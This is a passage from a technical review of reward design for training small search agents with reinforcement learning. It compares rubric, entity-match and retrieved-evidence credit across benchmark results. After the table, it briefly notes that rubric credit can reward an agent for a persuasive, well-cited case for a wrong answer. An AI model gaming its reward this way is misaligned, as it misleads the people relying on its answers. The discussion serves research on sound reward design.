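*Chaining the Evidence* includes an experiment on this question. The team trained the 4B agent again, this time giving the rubric reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones. The table compares it with the other 4B agents, all with 128,000 tokens of context:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
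| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Rubric credit for correct answers only | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Rubric credit for all rollouts | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Rewarding all rollouts for entity matches lowered the BrowseComp score from 17.5% to 13.3% and lowered the scores on the other three tests even more. The agent scored lower on all four tests than it had before reinforcement learning.

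The team's explanation is that training encouraged some wrong answers because they received positive advantages. This happens when a group has few correct answers or many rollouts that ran out of budget, both of which are common early in training. E-GRPO has the same weakness because its rewards for wrong answers can also exceed the group's average.

But E-GRPO also rewards wrong answers, and its agent scored higher than the one in the last row on all four tests, so positive advantages for wrong answers can't be the whole explanation.

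An agent can earn rubric credit by making a well-cited case for the wrong person, whereas E-GRPO gives credit only for names on the recorded list, which are more likely to lead towards the right answer.

The two rewards also treat correct answers differently. When all rollouts get rubric credit, a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on how many rubrics it meets. In E-GRPO it always earns 1, which leaves a larger gap between it and a well-supported wrong answer. The experiment gives reason for caution about rewarding wrong answers, but a direct test would train E-GRPO agents with the same entity lists and matcher, and change only which rollouts get credit for entity matches.

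### Credit for retrieved evidence

In an October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, rewarding evidence coverage showed no sign of the damage seen with the rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 questions with five rollouts per question. In one version, they added up to 0.25 to each rollout's reward for the evidence it had retrieved, whether its answer was right or wrong. The average answer score on seven tests rose from 51.25 to 52.64, though with 3,197 test questions, chance could produce a gain of that size.

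The credit in this study depended on the passages the search engine returned, so an agent couldn't earn it by writing persuasively. The outcome reward was also less strict because it measured word overlap with the correct answer, so a partly correct answer already earned some reward.

Huang and colleagues then applied the same credit more precisely. They compared searches made at the same step of different rollouts and adjusted the advantage only for the words of the query. A search that found more new evidence than the others got a higher advantage, while the rest of the rollout kept the advantage based on its answer. This raised the average to 54.34, a gain more than twice as large as the one from adding the credit to the whole rollout. On multi-step questions, the gain over training on answers alone was 4.81 points.

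E-GRPO credits every step of a rollout, including the one that went wrong, so it may miss much of the possible benefit. A program could record the thought in which each name first appears and reward only that thought or the search before it. This method would still need a way to avoid rewarding guesses.

The study also tested whether evidence should count only after the agent has found the facts that lead to it. In one question, the agent had to name the dynasty of the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174. In a single search, an agent found the king, Naratheinkha, and a passage saying that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but nothing saying that Narathu was his father. Under ordinary coverage, the agent gets credit for two of the three facts. Under the stricter rule, it gets credit for only one until it finds that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

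The stricter rule made little difference when credit went to the whole rollout, averaging 52.82 against 52.64 for the looser rule, but it did worse when credit went to individual searches, averaging 52.96 against 54.34. E-GRPO also ignores the order in which an agent finds the names, and these results give no reason to change that.

A much simpler signal worked almost as well. It checked only whether the correct answer, or a recorded alias of it, appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. Rewarding individual searches with this signal raised the average to 53.51. It did slightly better than evidence coverage on simple questions but worse on multi-step questions, where knowing the intermediate facts helps more.

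E-GRPO is meant to recover a training signal from groups in which every rollout fails. The most relevant test comes from Huang and colleagues. When they gave evidence credit only in groups where every rollout got the same answer score, which include the groups that fail completely, the average rose by 0.82 points over training on answers alone. When they gave it only in groups with different scores, the average rose by 2.77 points, close to the full gain of 3.09.

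Most of the benefit in that study came from groups that already had a training signal. Restricting the credit also reduced its total, so the two figures don't exactly measure the value of each kind of group. Deep-research questions are harder, and more of their groups fail completely, so tied groups could contribute more to an agent trained with E-GRPO.
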